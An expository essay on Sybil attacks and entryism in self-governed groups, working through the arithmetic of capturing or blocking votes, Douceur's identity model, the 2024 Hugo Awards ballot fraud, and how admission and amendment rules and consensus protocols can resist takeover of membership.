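# Sybil attacks on group membership and how self-governed groups decide who counts as a voter

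## What a voting rule takes for granted

A Sybil attack is an attempt to gain influence in a group or computer network by joining it under many identities. In a group that governs itself by voting, someone who appears on the list of voters as forty people can cast forty votes, and with enough votes can pass a motion, defeat one or rewrite the group's constitution. Clubs, charities, online communities and blockchain-based organisations all face this problem, since each settles questions by counting votes and has to decide whose votes to count. Most research on Sybils, as the false identities are called, concerns how to detect them in a network. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) assume that no group will ever find them all, and that a single vote can tip a majority decision.

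An association of 100 people runs a village hall and votes by name. The secretary reads out each name in the register of members, someone answers yes or no for it, and a motion passes if more than half of the names get a yes. The *electorate* is the set of identities whose votes count in a given decision. A *genuine member* is a real person who has a right to vote and stands behind exactly one of those identities. A *Sybil* is a fake or duplicate identity, run by someone who already has an identity in the group or has no right to one. The *threshold* is the fraction of the vote that a motion has to exceed, here one half.

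If the motion fails, the *status quo* stays in force. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, stress that a vote on a single proposal is always a choice between the proposed state of affairs and the present one, so a "no" is a vote for the status quo. The association also has an *admission rule* for adding people to the register and removing them, and an *amendment rule* for changing its own rules, including the admission rule.

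In a village hall, neighbours would notice if one person answered to forty names. Remote voting removes that check, and ordinary associations now allow it. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, publishes a model set of rules, *Constitution of a Charitable Incorporated Organisation* (2023), under which members vote by a show of hands unless the chair or a tenth of the members present demand a counted poll. An optional clause lets them vote by post or email instead. An email vote must carry the member's name at the top and whatever authentication the voting procedure specifies, and at least two independent scrutineers supervise the count of names.

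### The list behind the fraction

A majority means more than half of some total, so a majority rule depends on what that total is. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Robert's Rules of Order, the standard American manual of meeting procedure, gives the votes cast as the default, so 9 votes out of 17 are enough and an abstention has no effect on the result. A society may instead require a majority of the members present or of the entire membership, in which case an abstention has the same effect as a "no".

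A voting rule can measure "yes" votes against the entire membership or against the votes cast, and an attacker exploits the two differently. If the denominator is the entire membership, a false name on the register makes a proposal harder to pass even if nobody votes in that name. If the denominator is the votes cast, a Sybil must vote to matter, but its vote weighs more whenever a genuine member doesn't vote. Either way, the denominator depends on the register, because only people on it can be present as voters or cast a vote. Whoever controls the register therefore controls both numbers in the fraction. Adding a friendly voter raises both the "yes" votes and the total, while removing an opponent lowers only the total.

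Under the Charity Commission's model, the trustees control who is a member. They may refuse an applicant if they believe that is in the charity's best interests. The applicant can appeal, but only to the same trustees, whose decision is final. They may also remove a member after giving reasons and at least 21 days' notice. The members elect the trustees at the annual meeting, so current members choose the people who decide on future members. Anyone who doubts that a voter is qualified must object at the meeting where the vote takes place, and the chair's decision is final. This may work when the voters are acquaintances meeting in person, but it offers little protection against a group of plausible strangers voting by email.

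The same document sets a much stricter rule for amendments, which need 75% of the votes cast at a general meeting or the written agreement of every member. German law is similar. Under the civil code, in the extract published by the federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin, *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*), a majority of votes cast decides an association's ordinary business and three-quarters of votes cast can amend its articles, unless the articles provide otherwise. Every member has the right to leave, with at most two years' notice. The articles should contain provisions on joining, but the founders decide what those provisions are.

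Some groups require a smaller majority to change their membership rules than to change other rules. The constitution of Cottingham U3A (2025), a local learning group for mostly retired people, has two parts. Amending Part 1 takes at least two-thirds of the members present and voting, while amending Part 2, which opens with the clause on membership, takes a simple majority. The national body to which the group belongs must also consent in writing to any change in Part 2. Without that requirement, a simple majority could redefine the membership on its own.

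Theorists have tended to take the list as given too. *In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) asks what decision rule a new community of equals should adopt, and derives an answer from a few axioms. Every vote must end in acceptance or rejection, an accepted proposal must stay accepted if more people approve it, and it must not matter which people approve, a requirement called anonymity. The only rules that meet these requirements accept a proposal when more than a certain fraction approve. A further axiom, that two incompatible proposals can never both pass, raises the fraction to at least one half, and a preference for the fewest approvals sets it at one half. Anonymity is hard to object to, but Sybils rely on it, since it gives a fake's approval as much weight as anybody else's. At the end of the paper, Abramowitz and colleagues call the fixed set of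 agents "a key assumption" and grant that any self-governed community must determine whose votes count.

### How many fakes it takes

The cost of capturing a vote follows from the threshold. Let the association have *n* genuine members, of whom *h* support a motion, and let the motion pass if more than a fraction *q* of the votes are "yes". Everyone votes. An attacker who wants the motion passed adds *s* fakes, all voting "yes", so there are now *h* + *s* "yes" votes out of *n* + *s*. The motion passes if

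*h* + *s* > *q*(*n* + *s*).

Each fake adds one vote to the left side and only *q* to the right, since the bar rises as the electorate grows. The attacker's net gain per fake is 1 − *q*. The shortfall at the start was *qn* − *h*, so the attacker needs

*s* > (*qn* − *h*)/(1 − *q*).

If 30 of 100 genuine members favour a proposal, an attacker needs 41 fake members to pass it by simple majority, with 71 votes out of 141. The attacker needs 111 fakes if the rule requires more than two-thirds of the vote, and 181 if it requires more than three-quarters.

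Someone who wants to stop a change has an easier sum to do. Suppose that all *n* genuine members want the motion and the attacker's fakes all vote "no". The "yes" votes stay at *n*, and each fake lifts the bar by *q*. The motion fails once *n* is no longer more than *q*(*n* + *s*), which happens when

*s* ≥ *n*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

For 100 members, that is 100 fakes at a threshold of one half, 50 at two-thirds and 34 at three-quarters. The table compares the results, with the fakes' share of the enlarged electorate in brackets.

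| Votes needed to pass | Fakes needed to pass a motion that 30 of 100 members support | Fakes needed to block a motion that all 100 members support |
|---|---|---|
| More than one half | 41 (29%) | 100 (50%) |
| More than two-thirds | 111 (53%) | 50 (33%) |
| More than three-quarters | 181 (64%) | 34 (25%) |

The exact counts depend on whether the rule says "at least" or "more than". In Robert's Rules of Order, a two-thirds vote means at least two-thirds, so a motion with 67 votes out of 101 fails but one with 68 out of 102 passes. On that reading, the two-thirds row becomes 110 and 51, and a requirement of at least three-quarters gives 180 and 34.

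A higher threshold thus makes capture harder and obstruction easier. In the derivation, a fake "yes" gains the attacker 1 − *q* and a fake "no" gains *q*, so at a threshold of three-quarters each fake counts three times as much toward blocking a motion as toward passing one. Sybils must make up more than *q* of the electorate to pass a motion that no genuine member supports, but only 1 − *q* to block one that every genuine member supports. These two shares always add up to one, so no threshold can raise both above a half.

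Shahaf and colleagues name two properties a group would want its voting rule to have. *Safety* means that Sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine members, and *liveness* means that the genuine members can change it even if every Sybil opposes them. They require both because a group that never changes anything would satisfy safety alone. The rules they design to provide both work only while the share of Sybils stays below a known limit.

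Unanimity is the extreme case. Under the German civil code, changing an association's purpose requires the consent of every member, and those who miss the meeting must consent in writing. Fake members, however many, cannot override one genuine member's objection, but a single false name on the register can block the change indefinitely if no one replies under it.

Real votes are rarely unanimous, so blocking a motion usually takes fewer fakes than the table suggests. If 80 of the 100 genuine members want a change, blocking it takes 60 fakes at one half, 20 at two-thirds and only 7 at three-quarters. Blocking a motion is also harder to notice than passing one, because an unexpected pass raises questions about who voted for it, while a narrow failure to reach three-quarters looks like ordinary disagreement. The fakes may also defeat a motion to tighten the admission rule.

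Someone who controls the register can capture a vote by removing opponents, and for any threshold above a simple majority this takes fewer changes than adding fake supporters. Each opponent removed reduces the shortfall in votes by *q*, while each fake supporter reduces it by 1 − *q*. In the association with 30 supporters, a simple majority takes 41 removals, the same as the number of fakes needed, but a two-thirds majority takes 56 removals or 111 fakes, and a three-quarters majority takes 61 or 181. High thresholds therefore give much less protection against whoever keeps the list than against an outsider adding fake members.

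All these figures assume that every genuine member votes, as Shahaf and colleagues also assume in their model; *Safe Voting* (2020) extends the analysis to members who abstain. Where the rules count only votes cast, *n* is the number of genuine members who vote, which can be small. The quorum suggested in the Charity Commission's model is 5% of the members or three people, whichever is greater. To pass an amendment with 75% of the votes cast, an attacker needs 300 fakes if all 100 members of an association vote against it, but only 30 if just ten members vote and all oppose it.

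The table shows how many fake identities an attacker needs, and requiring more of them protects a group only to the extent that identities are hard to obtain. If joining requires only a new email address, registering 181 fakes instead of 41 takes an extra afternoon of typing. Genuine members cannot offset the fake votes, because each of them has one vote however strongly they feel. Even a very high threshold therefore leaves the outcome to whoever is willing to register the most names.

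### A real person, and a person with a right to vote

In July 2024 the administrators of the Hugo Awards, the science-fiction prizes that members of the World Science Fiction Society vote on each year, found suspicious patterns in voters' names on the final ballot. According to Glasgow 2024 (2024), the convention that ran the awards that year, one group of voters had second names that were identical except for the first letter, which changed in alphabetical order, and another group had names that were translations of consecutive numbers. The society's constitution allows only "natural persons" to vote, with one ballot each. The administrators threw out 377 of the 3,813 ballots, about a tenth. Many of the fraudulent votes favoured one finalist, who did not win once those votes were removed. The administrators had no evidence that the finalist knew of the scheme.

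According to the same statement, the administrators had also received a confidential report that at least one sponsor had paid for large numbers of people to join, refunding the membership fee once they confirmed that they had voted as the sponsor wished. Glasgow 2024 disallowed only the votes it had positively identified as not coming from natural persons, so the ballot of a real person who voted once and took the refund would still have counted.

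Whether an identity belongs to one real person who has no other identity in the group is a question of fact, but a small group may lack the resources to answer it, and without an authority to certify identities there may be no general way to do so. Which real people should have a vote depends on what the group is for, and checking faces, passports or telephone numbers can't settle that. Suppose that 41 people from the next village join the hall association the week before a vote on selling the hall. All of them are real, and each is registered only once. This is *entryism*, in which real people join a group to change its decisions. The formula for capture gives the same result as it does for 41 fakes, and the existing members may feel just as cheated. But a Sybil's operator has taken votes that belong to nobody, while the newcomers can reply that the association admitted them as members.

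An association cannot vote on who should vote, because that ballot would also need an electorate. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and it has no agreed solution. In practice, founders avoid the problem. Under the Charity Commission's model, for example, they name the first trustees in the constitution, and those trustees decide who else may join.

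## What makes an identity fake

A secretary who admits members by email sees names and messages, but not the people who send them. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes the same problem in computer networks. Peer-to-peer systems keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single broken or hostile machine can destroy it, but this fails if one machine is posing as several under different names. Douceur called forging names in this way a Sybil attack. *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (Yu, 2011) traces the term to a book about a patient with sixteen personalities.

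### Douceur's model and its four results

Douceur distinguishes entities from identities. An entity is an actual participant, such as a computer or the person who runs it. An identity is what an entity presents to the others, and it must persist from one message to the next. All entities share one communication channel, which delivers each message to all the others within a bounded time. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each. Faulty entities may do anything their resources allow, including presenting extra identities. One correct entity has to decide which identities to accept.

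The model makes defense easier by assuming that nobody can jam the channel and that cryptography works. But it excludes direct links between two entities, because a physical wire would already identify whoever is at the other end. Without a trusted agency, the secretary can either test an identity directly or rely on identities already on the register to vouch for it. Douceur proves two results about each method.

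Two identities can show directly that they belong to different entities only by doing something that one entity could not do alone. The secretary might therefore give every applicant a task that uses most of an ordinary participant's resources. The task could be to reply within a short time, store a large amount of incompressible data, or solve a puzzle. In Douceur's puzzle, the secretary sends a random number and the applicant looks for two more, so that when all three are joined and scrambled by a standard function, the result ends in a set number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work of finding an answer, but checking an answer remains quick.

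The first result is that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the group is willing to admit can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. The admission task must be easy enough for that weakest participant, so the attacker can complete it ρ times. If the village association admitted anyone who solved a computational puzzle, a computer 41 times as fast as the slowest laptop in the village could supply the 41 fake members that a motion with 30 supporters needs for a simple majority.

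The tests must also be simultaneous. An attacker who faces them one at a time can reuse the same resources for each, so even the weakest machine can pass as any number of participants. Storage is a partial exception, because the secretary can keep asking for new excerpts of the data, but honest members would then have to give up most of their disk space for as long as they belonged.

Suppose instead that the secretary accepts anyone vouched for by *q* accepted identities. Attackers who hold *q* accepted identities can then add as many fake identities as they like. This takes *q* attackers, or a smaller number *f* whose combined resources equal those of *q* + *f* of the weakest participants. If the association requires five sponsors, five colluding members can add unlimited fake members, and so can two members with the combined resources of seven of the weakest.

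The fourth result is that vouching can fail against a single attacker with minimal resources if the honest participants test identities at different times. If each applicant needs *q* vouchers, the attacker shows one name to the first *q* honest participants, a second name to the next *q*, and so on. With 100 honest participants and five vouchers per applicant, the attacker can get 20 names accepted. A system that can tolerate one-third of its identities being false could then tolerate only one-sixtieth of its participants being attackers.

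### The assumptions behind the conclusion

Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically centralised authority, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions". All participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time, and an applicant who relied on vouching would need more people to vouch for them than there are attackers in the whole system.

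Later papers sometimes drop the exception. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) cites Douceur for the claim that nobody can prevent the replication of identities in an open system without a trusted authority. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) keeps the exception, stating that prevention is impossible "unless special assumptions are made".

Douceur calls the conditions for this exception unrealistic only for large distributed systems, so it can still matter to a group that votes. People in a village hall have one body each, and a count of raised hands tests all of them at once. Ford (2020) bases an online voting scheme on this fact in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*. People gather in person, and each leaves with one anonymous voting token. If several towns hold gatherings, all of them must close their doors at the same moment, which meets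 Douceur's requirement that everyone be tested simultaneously.

Douceur's model also leaves out much that real participants know about one another, including where messages come from and any history the participants share. *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, by Bazzi and Konjevod, adds location to the model. Suppose two honest machines, A and B, are a distance *d* apart, and a single attacker is less than *d*/2 from A. Both machines time the replies to their messages. The attacker can delay a reply to seem farther away but cannot make a signal travel faster, so none of its identities can prove that it is within *d*/2 of B. Someone who stores *n* copies of a file with identities provably near A, and *n* more with identities provably near B, knows that at least *n* different machines hold the file, though not which ones. That is enough to keep files safe, but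 in an election it would only set a minimum on the number of people behind the ballots, without showing which ballots to throw out.

SybilGuard relies on existing relationships between people. An attacker can invent any number of identities but can persuade only a few honest people to vouch for them, so the protocol can limit how many fakes an honest participant accepts. It does not try to exclude every fake. Yu explains in a later tutorial that a system that can survive some hostile participants only needs to keep fakes below the share it tolerates. For many agreement protocols, that limit is one-third of all identities, or *n*/2 fakes alongside *n* honest participants.

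Blockchains make influence depend on resources such as computing power or money. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) contains an impossibility proof that depends on attackers creating Sybils without using any resources, and notes that requiring resources often removes the difficulty. If votes are proportional to resources, splitting them among many names gains no extra votes. But such a system no longer counts people, and Ford describes its principle as "one dollar, one vote".

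A central authority does not guarantee safety. Yu observes that Amazon runs its recommendation system centrally, yet people can still distort its ratings with extra accounts. The authority has to tie each identity to a human being, which usually means looking at private information. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes leaving that task to states, which already do it. Douceur adds that some systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. A storage network that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on the body that allocates those addresses, and a change in how addresses work can undo the network's protection. Similarly, a club that allows one vote per telephone number depends on the telephone companies, and Ford points out that anyone can buy more numbers.

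### A genuine identifier

Douceur allows each entity one legitimate identity but does not say which one is legitimate when an entity presents several. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Genuine Global Identifiers and their Mutual Sureties*, decide by the order in which the identities were declared. In their model, an identity is a public key, a long number that anyone may see, paired with a secret key that the owner uses to sign statements. A person becomes the rightful owner of a public key by declaring it as an identity, and nobody can declare the same key again.

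A genuine identifier is unique, meaning that no two people share it, and singular, meaning that no person has two. If someone declares several, the first is genuine and the rest are Sybils. Without this rule, a person with two identifiers would have no genuine one and would lose a vote they were entitled to.

Two identities with the same owner are duplicates, and one of them may well be genuine. Shahaf and colleagues call the owner corrupt, and they call a person who never declares a Sybil honest. Because "Sybil" describes an identity rather than a person, a group that deletes every Sybil still has the owner on its register with one valid vote. Whether to fine or expel that person is a separate decision.

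*Sybil-Resilient, Egalitarian and Just Digital Currency* (Gurin-Schleifer, Poupko and colleagues, 2020) proposes fines. In its model, every identity earns one coin per round, and a genuine identity counts as corrupt if it has a link to a Sybil. When the community exposes a Sybil, the identities linked to it owe twice what it earned, and the debt passes through any other Sybils until it reaches real people. In a simulation of 60 honest identities, 40 corrupt ones and 20 Sybils over 500 rounds, coins in circulation plus fines collected as tax totalled exactly 50,000, or 500 for each of the 100 real people, including the corrupt ones.

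Yu, by contrast, calls every identity of a malicious user a Sybil, and *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) applies the word to every identity whose owner controls at least one other. If 50 of an association's 100 members each register a second name, the register holds 150 names. Going by the order of declaration, only the 50 second names are Sybils, a third of the electorate. Under either of the other definitions, 100 names are Sybils, or two-thirds. A claim that a voting rule tolerates a given share of Sybils therefore means little without knowing which definition it uses.

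The 2019 definition is meant for a world in which every human being may have an identity. An association must also require that the identity's owner be entitled to vote in it, because an invented name may be the only identity an outsider has ever declared. The definition applies to people, not to software, which anyone can copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying each AI agent to a human principal, so that others can tell when several agents belong to one owner.

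Nobody can tell whether an identity is genuine by examining it alone, because the answer depends on what other identities its owner has declared. Friends are little help, because they may not know about the others. Ford argues that people who have heard a colleague play the piano can vouch that the colleague plays, but people who haven't cannot vouch that the colleague doesn't, and a second identity is just as easy to hide.

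### Hard cases

A perfect identity check would always establish who a person is and what other identities they hold. A group could run it once, when someone joins, or at every vote.

| Case | Condition that fails | Would a check on joining catch it? | Would a check at every vote catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new key replaces a lost one | First declared, unless the new key formally replaces the old | Yes, if the member must enrol again | Yes |
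| Two people share an account | Unique | No | Yes, if the wrong one votes |
| Someone steals an identity | Unique | No | Yes |
| Someone votes for a dead member | None, but the owner is gone | No | Yes |
| A real member takes money to vote as told | None | No | No |
| A friend joins for one vote | None | No | No |

Taken literally, the definition misclassifies an honest member's replacement for a lost key as a Sybil, so Shahaf and colleagues let a declaration name the identity it replaces. These declarations form a chain, and only the last identity in it is current. A thief could make the same declaration, so they suggest that the new identity take effect only after everyone who vouched for the old one has vouched again, which gives those people a reason to check with the owner. *LinkDID* (2023) describes a scheme that keeps the identifier, attaches a new key to it and invalidates the old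 key. If a group issues a new password but leaves the old one working, anyone who finds the old password can use it as a duplicate identity.

A couple who share an email address and a single membership are two people behind one identity. If neither has another membership, the group counts too few people, but nobody gains an extra vote. If one of them also has a separate membership, that person influences two votes. Checking identity at every vote can ensure that the registered owner casts the ballot, but it does not establish which of the two decided how to vote.

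Stealing an identity is impersonation, and it adds no name to the register. *A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* (2010) calls an identity unique if nobody else can use it, and treats distinctness as a separate property, which a Sybil attack violates. Theft and Sybil attacks therefore need different defences. A password can keep a thief out of someone else's account, but it doesn't stop one person from opening five accounts, a limit that Bazzi and Konjevod note for authentication in general.

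Stealing an opponent's vote also shifts the result more than inventing a supporter, because it adds a "yes" and removes a "no" without enlarging the electorate. If 30 of 100 members support a motion and everyone votes, an attacker needs 21 stolen votes or 41 fake members for a simple majority, and 46 stolen votes or 181 fake members to win more than three-quarters of the vote.

A genuine identity is unique, singular and the first that its owner declared, and nothing in this definition makes it lapse when the owner dies. The published version of the paper, *Genuine Personal Identifiers and Mutual Sureties for Sybil-Resilient Community Growth* (2020), leaves birth and death to future work. Gurin-Schleifer and colleagues let genuine identities disappear at random, but in their model news of a death has to come from outside the system. A nephew who votes in his late aunt's name is an impersonator,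 but he affects the votes cast as a Sybil would, because no living member loses a vote. A check at the vote would stop him, but his aunt would still count towards the total membership until someone removed her from the register.

A member who takes money to vote as told meets every condition, as would any real Hugo voter who accepted a refund. Ford describes an organisation that secretly hires real people to attend a gathering and vote as instructed, and he counts their tokens as legitimate. He proposes letting voters give the buyer dummy tokens that look real, so that the buyer cannot tell whether they voted as agreed. Buying an opponent's vote changes the count exactly as stealing it does, so 21 bribes would be enough. Persuading an opponent has the same effect on the count. If the member sells the password instead, the buyer casts the vote, and a check at the vote would expose the buyer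 as it would a thief.

The recruited friend may be unpaid and sincerely agree with the motion. This is entryism on the smallest scale. As with the 41 people from the next village, nobody has told the association anything untrue. If the existing members object, they have to appeal to their rules on who may join and how soon a new member may vote.

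## Amendment rules when the membership can change

An association's rules on who may join are only as strong as its procedure for amending them, since anyone able to change the rules can undo them. A new group that wants to vote on its voting rule already needs a rule for that vote, then another to choose that one, and so on without end. Abramowitz and colleagues avoid this regress by having the founders agree on axioms instead. They then work out how the group can use the resulting rule to amend the rule itself.

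### Raising and lowering the threshold

The founders start from simple majority, the lowest threshold the axioms allow. Some members may later want a higher one, perhaps to protect minorities. In the model, each member has an ideal threshold between one half and unanimity, and approves a change only if the new threshold lies between the current one and that ideal. A member whose ideal is 60% would approve a move from 50% to 55%, but not to 65%.

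Abramowitz and colleagues then add an "anti-hypocrisy" axiom, which they call posterior consistency. It allows a group to adopt a new threshold only if the vote to adopt it would also pass under the new threshold. Suppose an association of 100 members decides by simple majority, and 60 of them vote to require more than three-quarters in future. Without the axiom, the change would pass, and reversing it would then take 76 votes. The axiom requires 76 votes to adopt the change as well.

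A vote to lower the threshold has to pass under the rule in force, which is the higher of the two. In either direction, then, a change from threshold *q* to *q*′ among *n* members needs

approvals > max(*q*, *q*′) × *n*.

If several changes meet this test, a further axiom selects one that no majority would trade for another, which is the one furthest from the current threshold. Suppose 60 of the 100 members want 75%, ten want 60% and 30 want to keep simple majority. A 75% threshold fails because only 60 members approve it. The highest threshold that can pass is 60%, which 70 members approve. A more cautious version of the procedure always moves to the nearest threshold that passes, but a group that starts from simple majority and repeats it until nothing more changes reaches the same threshold.

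Without the protection against lowering, a high threshold means little. *How to Amend a Constitution*, by Abramowitz, Talmon and Shapiro, gives an example in which three-fifths of the voters want something that needs two-thirds. If a simple majority can amend the rules, they can lower the threshold to three-fifths and get their way. Barberà and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), a study of which constitutions survive their own amendment rules, describes a real case in California. Until 2000, school bonds there needed two-thirds of the vote, but a ballot measure could change that requirement with a simple majority, an arrangement Barberà and Jackson call "inherently unstable". Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% and passed with 53.4%, which was less than the new threshold and well below the two-thirds that Abramowitz and colleagues' procedure would have required.

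### What a few new names can do

Each of these tests uses a fraction of *n*, which the model keeps fixed. Abramowitz and colleagues acknowledge this as a key assumption. Suppose a group of ten decides by simple majority, and seven members want a threshold of 65% while the other three prefer the present rule. Seven is more than 6.5, so the change passes, and future decisions will need seven votes instead of six.

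If three more identities, all preferring simple majority, join before the vote, the change fails because seven out of 13 is only 54%, although none of the original ten has changed their mind. The seven could still pass a threshold of 53%, but that would not help them, because a motion would then need seven votes out of 13, as it already does under simple majority. One extra identity would have been enough to defeat the 65% proposal, since seven out of 11 is just under 64%.

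The group's decision rule also depends on whether the secretary processes a few applications before or after the meeting that adopts the 65% threshold. If the new names arrive afterward, lowering the threshold again takes more than 65% of the members, so the three original opponents would need 11 allies to reach 14 votes out of 21.

### Two-step capture

A charter that is hard to amend can still be easy to capture if changing the membership is easier than changing the charter. Consider a club of 100 that admits members by simple majority but requires more than two-thirds of the vote to amend its charter. A bloc of 51 cannot amend the charter if the other 49 object. But it can admit 48 allies, and together they hold 99 of 148 votes (66.9%), enough to rewrite the charter. This breaks no rule, and the 48 may all be real people.

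The bloc can also expel opponents if expulsion requires only a simple majority. The table shows how many allies or expulsions a bloc of 51 needs when all members vote.

| Votes needed to amend the charter | Allies to admit | Opponents to expel |
|---|---|---|
| More than two-thirds | 48 | 24 |
| More than three-quarters | 97 | 33 |
| More than nine-tenths | 391 | 44 |
| All members | Impossible | 49 |

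Raising the amendment threshold slows a bloc that can admit allies as voters, but it doesn't make its task much harder, particularly if the allies are fake identities. Even a unanimity rule fails if the bloc can expel everyone who disagrees.

Ordinary charities have a similar weakness. Under the Charity Commission's model constitution, a bloc large enough to elect sympathetic trustees could have those trustees admit its allies as members. At a later meeting, the enlarged bloc could reach the 75% needed to amend the constitution.

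Extending posterior consistency to membership, by requiring that the enlarged group would also approve of the enlargement, offers no protection here. The 48 allies would presumably approve of their own admission, and after an expulsion the people most likely to object no longer have a vote.

Making admission at least as hard as amendment does help. Two-step capture, in which a bloc changes the membership and then the charter, needs a bloc that is large enough to do the first but too small to do the second. No such bloc exists if both take the same majority. Expulsions and changes to the admission rule must also require that majority, or the bloc will start by relaxing the admission rule. Making admission harder than amendment adds little, because a bloc that can amend the charter can usually lower the admission threshold first. This argument assumes that the bloc's allies vote as it expects,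 but in some models voters try to predict how newcomers will vote. Freezing the list of voters before a ballot would only delay the bloc.

However, a strict admission rule entrenches existing members. With a two-thirds threshold, any 34 of the 100 members can turn away every applicant. If those 34 stay while others resign or die, they become a majority after 33 departures and hold more than two-thirds of the votes after 50. The rule also protects fake members who joined earlier. A club with 100 genuine members and 50 fake ones cannot expel the fakes by a vote of more than two-thirds, because the genuine members make up exactly two-thirds. *How to Amend a Constitution* warns that a group whose rules are too difficult to change may face a revolt.

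An easy admission rule can entrench people too. The 51 members who can admit their friends by simple majority can also refuse everybody else's. They may capture the group in one evening, while the group of 34 has to wait years for enough people to leave. Mistakes in admission are also harder to correct than other mistakes, such as a bad budget, because they change who votes on the correction. Barberà and Jackson note in passing that a group may have no way to revoke a membership once it has granted it.

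A group can guard against entrenchment better by writing conditions of entry into its charter, and admitting anyone who meets them without a vote, than by letting a simple majority choose new members. The majority then cannot pick its allies, and a third of the members cannot block every applicant. This works only if one attacker cannot meet the conditions repeatedly under different identities.

### Members who amend their own membership

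*Constitutional Consensus for Democratic Governance* (Keidar, Lewis-Pye and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) describes a software protocol with a single threshold for membership and amendment. It is for groups that run their affairs on the members' own smartphones, with no company or server in charge. The phones must agree on one order of events even if some of them fail or cheat, a problem that computer scientists call consensus. The participants decide on changes to the set of machines, with one vote each. Researchers have long studied how to make such changes safely, but according to Keidar and colleagues, earlier work either left open who decides or gave the decision to an administrator, a leading machine or the owners of tokens.

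The part of the constitution that they can amend has three components:

- the list of participants;
- the threshold, which is at least one half and less than one;
- the timeout, meaning the longest delay they expect for a message between working phones.

The rest of the protocol is fixed, including the decision-making procedure. Keidar and colleagues suggest that future work could make that procedure amendable too.

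The founders first sign an initial constitution. After that, each participant keeps a set of standing votes, which remain in force until the participant changes them. Participants vote yes or no on every possible member. A candidate joins if the share of current participants voting yes exceeds the threshold and the candidate consents. Consent is required because a member who never responds could halt the system. Participants also state the threshold they would like, and the protocol applies Abramowitz and colleagues' procedure to these votes. Keidar and colleagues call this procedure the *h*-rule, after the *h*-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The protocol sets the timeout with a rule that discards some of the most extreme votes.

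At a regular deadline, such as midnight every Tuesday, each phone submits the latest signed votes it has seen from everyone. Once the consensus protocol has ordered submissions from a large enough majority, every phone applies the same rules to the same votes and so calculates the same new constitution. The participants then use the protocol to make that decision final. Each phone that sees it become final sends a signed notice to both the old and the new members and stops taking part under the old constitution. A new member starts taking part once it has received these notices from more than the threshold share of the old members. The period under each constitution is called an epoch, and each epoch can produce at most one amendment.

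The old electorate thus decides who will be in the new one, and newcomers cannot vote until the next epoch. The same threshold applies to membership changes and to amending the threshold itself. If it is two-thirds, a bloc of 51 in a group of 100 cannot reach two-thirds by admitting allies, because it needs other members' votes to admit anyone.

Making several changes at once can still cause problems. Suppose the group of ten uses this protocol, starting from simple majority. In the same round of voting, seven members raise the threshold to 65% and six admit three newcomers who prefer simple majority. Both changes are valid because the protocol counts only the original ten members' votes. The next epoch begins with 13 members, of whom only seven, or 54%, support the new threshold. The other six cannot lower it, because that would take nine votes. The result satisfies posterior consistency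 for the original ten members but not for the 13 it now governs.

The published rule for removing members is also odd, because existing members, like new ones, need yes votes from more than the threshold share. Read literally, the rule would let 34 members out of 100 expel anyone by withholding their approval when the threshold is two-thirds. That conflicts with the principle, which Keidar and colleagues endorse, that the status quo stands until enough people want to change it. They also state that a minority of Sybils cannot force changes in membership, but on this reading that would be true only of admissions. Requiring the same large majority to vote for an expulsion would remove the conflict.

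### What the protocol assumes about identities

Keidar and colleagues tie the threshold to the number of bad participants a group expects. Let *f* be the largest number of the *n* participants that might be faulty, which includes both Sybils and real members who cheat or whose phones fail. The threshold is then

*q* = (*n* + *f*)/(2*n*),

so a decision takes more than (*n* + *f*)/2 votes. Even if all *f* faulty participants vote for it, more than (*n* − *f*)/2 of the votes must come from honest participants, and that is a majority of them. With 100 participants and up to 30 faulty ones, the threshold is 65%. A decision takes 66 votes, and at least 36 of those come from the 70 honest participants.

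Honest participants can act without help from faulty ones only if *n* − *f* is also more than (*n* + *f*)/2, which means that fewer than a third of all participants are faulty. A threshold of one half corresponds to *f* = 0, so in this model a group that decides by simple majority is assuming that it has no Sybils.

This protects honest members from being outvoted but does not stop them from making mistakes. The protocol represents each participant as a public key. Keidar and colleagues describe the participants as people who know one another's identities, and they leave keeping out fakes to separate admission schemes. If the honest members mistake a convincing fake for a real person and decide to admit it, the protocol will admit it.

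Suppose 100 genuine members use a two-thirds threshold and mistakenly admit 51 fakes. A decision then takes 101 of 151 votes, so the fakes need the support of only 50 genuine members, which is less than a majority of them. The protocol's correctness proof assumes that every new constitution keeps the number of faulty participants within a set limit, but it does not show that membership votes will keep the number there.

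*Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2026) also applies a similar approach to budgets, elections and bylaws. It treats the list of members as part of the constitution, so changing the list takes more than the simple majority that decides ordinary business. In its example, a cooperative of five freelancers sets its budget by majority and amends its constitution by two-thirds. Three members can therefore decide how to spend the money, but they need a fourth to admit an ally.

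However, their framework allows a different threshold for each part of the constitution, which can make two-step capture possible again. If a community of 100 required 55% to change the membership and 75% to change the bylaws, 55 members could admit 80 allies. Together they would have 135 of 180 votes, exactly 75%, which is enough to change the bylaws if the rule requires "at least" 75%.

### Constitutions that would vote to keep themselves

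Barberà and Jackson ask which voting rules a group would leave unchanged. In their model, a constitution sets how many votes are needed to pass an ordinary proposal and how many are needed to change that threshold. The constitution is *self-stable* if no alternative to the ordinary threshold has enough supporters to replace it. Abramowitz and colleagues take members' preferred thresholds as given, but Barberà and Jackson derive them from how likely each voter is to favour change. Voters who are more likely to favour change prefer a lower threshold.

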